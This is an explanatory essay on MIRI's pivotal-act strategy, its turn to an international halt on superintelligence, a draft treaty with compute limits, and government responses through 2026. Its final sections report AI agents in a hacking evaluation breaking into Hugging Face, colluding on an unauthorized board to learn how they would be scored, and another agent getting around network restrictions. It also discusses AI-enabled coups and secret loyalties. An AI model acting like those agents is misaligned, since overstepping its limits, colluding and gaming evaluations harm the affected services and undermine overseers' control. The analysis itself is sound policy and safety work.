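| What the ban covers and how long it lasts | Hospitals want their computers back, and chip factories want to know what they may make | Bensinger wanted an indefinite pause; Soares gave no length |
| Who may inspect | Rivals can start rebuilding within days | Bensinger suggested that uploaded thinkers might track AGI projects, but not who would supervise them |
| How to punish violations | A nuclear-armed state may refuse to comply | Bensinger suggested local intervention; neither man proposed penalties or a court |
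| Who controls the AGI | It is still running and can do much more | MIRI wanted leaders who understand alignment and care about the common good |
| When control passes, and to whom | People will demand a date | Soares wanted a healthy process to take over after the acute risk period |

Soares came closest to naming somebody in 2023, when he wrote that states should ideally be the ones to build defensive technology, because they are at least partly legitimate. He thought that if somebody is building a superweapon and states don't respond, a private group may build something to thwart it, provided the group doesn't itself put people at great risk. He added that people who believe they meet this condition are often wrong. His answer helps to settle who may act, but not who runs the ban afterwards.

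Many of the directors' decisions would favor one side. If they ban the most advanced chips, Taiwan loses a large part of its economy, while a country without chip factories loses much less. If they exempt their own government's military, that government gains a lead over every other, but if they don't, the government may seize the project. If a nuclear-armed state starts to rebuild, they must attack it again, bargain with it or let the ban fail. By the time the long-term discussion begins, some people will be richer, safer or more powerful because of what the directors decided in the emergency.

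A long ban creates a further problem for Soares's rule, because it makes it unclear when the acute risk period ends. Bensinger expected that people would eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a personal computer, so somebody would have to keep enforcing the ban. If the period ends as soon as the ban works, the directors may start making lasting decisions in the first week, but if it ends only when the world no longer needs a ban, they may stay in power for decades.

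A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* thought that preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling the world forever. Soares's plan needs only the former. But even temporary control could have lasting effects. A ban enforced by the world's only AGI would involve both an AGI-enforced institution and a global concentration of power, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists among the developments that could shape the future for an extremely long time.

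The separation Soares wanted is therefore partly possible. The directors could decline to rule on religion, family life or the settlement of space, and people under a narrow ban would be much freer than people under an AI with a complete program for the future. But the directors can't keep the danger away without governing the computer industry, and governing it requires rules for appeals, punishments and choosing the directors' successors. They could write these rules before acting and ask governments to approve them. Soares didn't ask for this in his posts, and neither did MIRI in its 2017 strategy.

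### Cederborg's internal time pressure

Soares's plan also assumes that the deadline disappears along with the rival projects. In 2024 Thomas Cederborg, who writes on LessWrong about which goals an ambitious AI should have, argued that it might not. The people who remain may feel what he called "internal time pressure" to launch a sovereign AI with long-term goals that nobody has properly examined.

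In his original scenario, a limited AI shuts down all competing projects and uploads a team of designers. It keeps them calm and sane, and makes sure that the next AI will pursue whatever goal they give it. They can still choose a bad goal if they have to choose quickly. In the discussion that followed, he described a second version in which even more goes right:

1. A man called Dave launches a limited AI with permission from the UN Security Council. It permanently stops every unauthorized project, one of which would almost certainly have killed everyone.
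2. Internal pressure means that people must launch a sovereign AI very soon. Dave's AI leaves the choice of its goal to a worldwide electorate.
3. Researchers have already found many good goals, but one of the proposals has a flaw that nobody has noticed. It adds up everyone's wishes after rescaling them, so that nobody counts for more just because their wishes span a wider range of numbers.
4. The flawed proposal wins the political contest. The new AI builds a successor that works to reduce both suffering and the size of the population.
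5. A safety check fails. The designers have given a veto to a "last judge", an idealized version of a human mind, but it turns out to be too anxious to object to a future in which nobody suffers.
6. People live very pleasant lives, often for centuries, and the successor gradually persuades them that this is enough. Humanity dies out after a few dozen generations.

In Cederborg's scenario, no rival interferes and the technology does what its designers intended, but humanity still goes extinct because it had too little time to examine one proposal. He chose a gentle ending to show that the problem can remain even under very favorable assumptions. He worried more about goals that would produce something much worse than extinction, and wanted people to start studying such goals now.

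The second version takes the pressure for granted and doesn't explain its source. About 60 million people die every year, and a sovereign AI might be able to save most of them. Bensinger called a two-year delay in curing cancer an incredible tragedy on a human scale, but a rounding error compared with the whole future. Patients and their families would probably disagree, and because many of them vote, some of the pressure could come from them.

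A faction that expects to lose its majority would also have a reason to act while it still can. If supporters of an immediate launch have a 10 percent chance of gaining control each year, they are more likely than not to gain it within seven years.

The replies mostly concerned terminology. Cederborg originally wrote in his title that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy much time, and John Wentworth objected that something which doesn't buy ample time isn't a pivotal act. Martin Randall answered with MIRI's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which counts as pivotal even though they might fail. Wentworth agreed, but Cederborg changed the title anyway because he didn't want to imply that launching the limited AI had been good. Another commenter added that people may not be able to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal. None of this affects Cederborg's main argument, since the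 people in his scenario have the same few months or years whatever anyone calls the act.

Soares shared this worry. He wrote in 2023 that nobody should try to design a sovereign AI based on CEV under time pressure, or launch one alone after convincing themselves that it was ready. But his remedy in 2022 was to choose not to rush, and one group's choice doesn't bind the people who take over from it. To bind them, the project would need something like a constitution that a later majority can't easily change.

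The scenario is weak evidence of how likely such a failure is, because Cederborg invented both the hidden flaw and the timid judge. It does show that public approval isn't enough to prevent extinction. Humanity dies out even though the Security Council authorizes the first AI and a world electorate controls the second decision, a far more legitimate process than anything Soares required.

### Keeping a small group from taking over

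The project might also fall under the control of a few people who never meant to give power back. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 Forethought report. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop the attempt. Advanced AI could do much of their work and remove this check.

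Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could have AI systems made loyal to them personally, for example in the armed forces. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that many institutions then adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A project ready to carry out a pivotal act would have this kind of access.

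They propose safeguards that apply to both the AI and the people around it. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. Auditors should look for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from adding them. Developers should also disclose what their systems can do and share the most powerful abilities with several independent bodies, so that no single group has exclusive access.

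Some of these measures would help Soares. His plan fails if the AGI secretly obeys one director, so he has good reason to want audits. Other measures would prevent the act. Destroying other companies' computers is a crime in most countries, so a law-abiding AGI would refuse to do it without orders from a lawful authority. Davidson and colleagues would want it to refuse, but Soares, who expected that no authority would act in time, would think the refusal would probably lead to everyone's death.

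A compromise might let the project act in an emergency but limit what it can do afterward. For example, the AGI could be built so that the ban lapses after a year unless four of seven named governments vote to renew it. The directors would then know when they had to hand over control and to whom, and couldn't extend their own power. But the governments would have to agree to this in advance, and telling them about the plan would give them a chance to stop it. They might also let the ban lapse while AGI was still dangerous, and the race would start again.

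## MIRI's turn to an international halt and the record of governments, 2020 to 2026

Over about three years, MIRI stopped looking to an AGI project to end the acute risk period and started asking governments to do it. The change began when MIRI's own research failed, but MIRI first responded by trying to find better research.

### The failure of the 2017 research

In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". Its goal was to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong, but he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive.

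The three possible plans MIRI listed at that point were all technical, and none involved governments. It might house several approaches to alignment, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed program into later work. The list wasn't meant to be complete. But MIRI had the money to turn to politics, since it expected to spend more than $7.4 million that year, and an organization that took politics seriously as an alternative might have done so.

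Over the next two years, MIRI's staff mostly searched for better plans and wrote up their views, some of them in Yudkowsky's dialogues with Ngo. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and could only hope for a miracle.

### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME, he argued that survival would require governments to stop all large training runs, everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They would also have to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement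 built a GPU cluster, he wrote, they should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

Some readers accused him of calling for violence, or even for nuclear strikes. In notes added over the next two days, he said he meant conventional strikes by an alliance, and that any nuclear weapons would come from the other side in retaliation. He wrote that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, but that lawful force differs from unlawful force. He also wanted the allies to announce their intentions far in advance, so that no country would build a cluster believing they would back down. He was much more open here than when he had refused to name the pivotal act he preferred, and readers could now judge the risks of his plan.

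The threat to strike outsiders also answers Yudkowsky's 2008 objection to any strategy that needs everyone's cooperation. He still thought it would be impossible to get every country to join a halt voluntarily. But a few nuclear powers could impose one on the rest, so the plan needs agreement only among the strongest states.

His precedent was Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack made it technically harder for Iraq to build nuclear weapons but also led it to start a secret weapons program. A strike on a data center might likewise drive a country's AI work into hiding.

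Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his proposal. He called it a "last resort" and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. But he took some hope from people outside the AI industry, whose first reaction to the danger was often that nobody should build AGI.

### MIRI's explanation of the change

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, set out the new strategy in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published in January 2024. The top objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) dates the start of the change to mid-2023, soon after the *Time* article.

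Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public reaction in 2023 had given it more hope for politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some MIRI staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely AI was to cause a doomsday scenario.

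Even so, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity. He recommended it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* similarly described the staff as more hopeful about agreements between governments, "relatively speaking".

His account supports two readings of the change. MIRI may have judged politics on the evidence all along and changed its mind when the evidence changed, or it may have turned to governance only because alignment research had failed. The timing favors the first reading, since the research failed in 2020 but MIRI didn't turn to policy until 2023, after the public had reacted in a way the staff hadn't foreseen. MIRI had also reversed itself before. Bourgon recalls that its founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He adds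 that Yudkowsky abandoned this idea within a few years.

But the loss of technical hope could have produced the same change by itself. If an AGI project's chance of saving the world fell from 6 percent to 1 percent, an agreement with a steady 2 percent chance would become the better option even if nobody felt more hopeful about governments. Bourgon gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed. Yudkowsky's phrase "last resort" suggests that in his case the failure of alignment mattered more.

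A more serious criticism of the earlier plan is that MIRI had hardly tested its pessimistic forecast about politics. Bourgon writes that the organization had mostly worked on alignment and spoken to technical audiences. When Yudkowsky addressed the general public in an interview and an article, the response surprised his colleagues. This doesn't prove that people would have listened in 2015, before ChatGPT gave them a reason to worry.

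Alyssa Vance had argued in a comment on Critch's post that people who have prepared for a crisis benefit when it comes. Because MIRI started late, it also had no draft treaty ready when the issue drew public attention in 2023. Its technical governance team published one in November 2025. MIRI (2025) wrote in its fundraising post that the team was only beginning to move from high-level questions to concrete details.

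Lisa Thiergart, who worked on MIRI's strategy update, added a note to it disagreeing with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and that it should work on safety standards and try to persuade decision-makers at the laboratories. She thought this was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

### What became of the pivotal act

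Bourgon says in the update that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", which is a fair description of a pivotal act, though he doesn't use the term. According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky both believe that people at their present level of intelligence shouldn't be attempting alignment at all. They would prefer to raise human intelligence first, for example by uploading brains, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

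In effect, the footnote withdraws the plan for today's researchers to align an AGI and use it to stop the others. It keeps one of MIRI's old examples, the uploaded researchers, but people would now have to create the uploads without an AGI's help. A reader of the update asked whether enhancing human intelligence might be a better use of effort than seeking international cooperation. Another answered that uploading was probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was only a few years away. If that is right, the halt would have to last decades before MIRI's preferred solution could begin.

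Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to a wider public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn* quotes their central claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms people at all mental tasks. The claim does not rule out building one safely with better methods, and Bourgon wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never did.

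MIRI has since run the campaign like an ordinary advocacy group. According to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI published an op-ed in *The Hill*, a newspaper read by American politicians, and Soares took part in a public debate that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson closed by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence.

### The draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so the coalition would have to stop everyone.

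The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI. Developers count this in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication.

| Training run | Number of operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | More than 10²³ | Banned |
| Any run between 10²² and the relevant ban | | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
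| Any smaller run | Up to 10²² | Free |

Some models already in use took more computation to train than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a larger successor.

The coalition would enforce these limits by controlling the chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to keep the hardware in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and track every new AI chip to its destination.

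Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore do small experiments, but a banned training run would be impractical.

Larger hidden clusters are harder to deal with. The authors think intelligence agencies could find a data center with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A cluster of 1,000 would complete a banned training run in about 12 days. With present methods, that run would produce only a model like those already in use, so a hidden cluster of this size becomes dangerous mainly if somebody finds better methods.

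This is why the draft also bans research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week. Ngo and Yudkowsky used a much slower rate in 2022. After seven years, their system of 44,000 chips would need about 20 chips at the newer rate, instead of 1,000 at theirs.

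A ban on research is harder to verify than a ban on large computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions on research are normally a bad idea, but they think the agreement would fail without them.

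### Who would govern the halt

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that initially has no other members. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them, so the United States and China could rewrite the agreement without a vote from other countries that had joined, such as Brazil.

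The consensus rule also weakens the inspections. If somebody reports a secret AI project, the coalition can demand access to the site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Council approves. As long as the Council has two members, the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each country use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

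A country that breaks the rules would normally face sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, including hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centers, against any state, member or not, that it credibly believes is trying to build a superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and state when it will stop, and it could not annex any territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

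Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. But Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many lawyers reject its use against a danger that isn't yet imminent. A country that never joined the agreement hasn't accepted a looser rule. The review is weakest for the states best able to launch a strike, since the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

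The halt would last until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several signs of this, such as a record of solving alignment problems over many years, agreement among experts on the methods, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. They would let political leaders add requirements about unemployment or concentrated power. Bourgon had warned that regulators might struggle to tell when it is safe to proceed. Because two governments would each hold a veto on the Council, either could keep the ban in place long after the other thought it was safe to end.

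### The halt compared with a pivotal act

The halt has the same aim as the pivotal act it replaced. Both require worldwide control over powerful computers, and both allow force against people who refuse. A treaty that worked would count as a pivotal act. Under the draft treaty, however, states act instead of a laboratory, following rules they published beforehand, and nobody needs to align an AGI first.

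A failed treaty would also be easier to recover from than a failed pivotal act. If a team launches an AGI that turns out to be misaligned, everyone may die, whereas the collapse of a treaty returns the world to the race it was already in. That race might go faster than before, because the draft treaty allows factories to keep making chips, but humanity could still try something else.

The draft also covers much of what Soares left open for the period after a pivotal act. It provides for inspections, penalties and appeals, and names the governments in charge. It also responds to the objection that such a system could help authoritarian governments. MIRI's governance team accepts that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but thinks the present course is worse, because control of an aligned superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people with little public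 oversight. Critics had made the same argument against MIRI's earlier plan, in which a laboratory preparing a pivotal act would also have given a few people control with little public oversight.

The agreement depends on support from politicians, which Scher and colleagues admit it doesn't yet have. They propose a gradual approach that starts with transparency and measures to build trust, as arms control often has. This reliance on politicians makes the record of governments since 2022 more important to MIRI's present plan than it was to the old one.

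### Testing the forecasts of 2022

Critch had predicted that laboratories could win outside help by showing influential people what their AI could do. Yudkowsky and Wentworth expected institutions to fail anyway. By early October 2026, each side had some evidence in its favor.

The European Union has done the most to bind AI companies by law. Its lawmakers added much of the AI Act's text on general-purpose models after ChatGPT surprised them, which is roughly how Critch thought regulation would come about. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that make these models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. But the law doesn't ban large training runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's proposed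 limit, poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

In the United States, binding rules have come mainly from the states. Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

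The most dramatic demonstration of AI's abilities was an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

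Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, another of its agents got around network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to control its pace, and Altman agreed. MIRI wrote in a post about these events that over a thousand employees of AI companies had called for a possible slowdown.

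The US government's response was much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The same day, the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said the country would not slow down.

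| Development | Legal force | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Duties and fines, but no limit on size |
| State laws in Illinois and New York | Binding | Duties on developers, but no halt |
| OpenAI's pauses | The company's own decision | Stopped some training for a time |
| White House accord | Promise | None required |
| US-China dialogue | Diplomatic commitment | None required |

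The agreement with China is the best evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. He had doubted that today's governments could match even the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios. If the channel works, the two governments will have come close to matching the hotline before anyone has built a superintelligence. They are still very far from a joint halt. MIRI has tried to encourage one by compiling Chinese statements in favor of international AI governance since 2017, but such statements are easy to make and don't show that China would accept inspectors.

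Critch was therefore right that frightening AI abilities would attract outside attention, but his opponents have so far been right that this attention wouldn't lead to a ban. It is too soon to judge the effect of the Hugging Face breach, which happened less than three months before Trump signed the accord, because governments can take longer than that to respond. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis.

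In 2022, neither side predicted which institutions would try to slow down. Critch expected officials to impose restraint, while his opponents expected almost no restraint. After OpenAI's systems escaped its control in 2026, the company stopped some of its own work and asked for mandatory national rules, but the president of the United States refused to slow the industry. OpenAI can end its pause when it decides its safeguards are good enough, and no American law requires a government inspector to agree.
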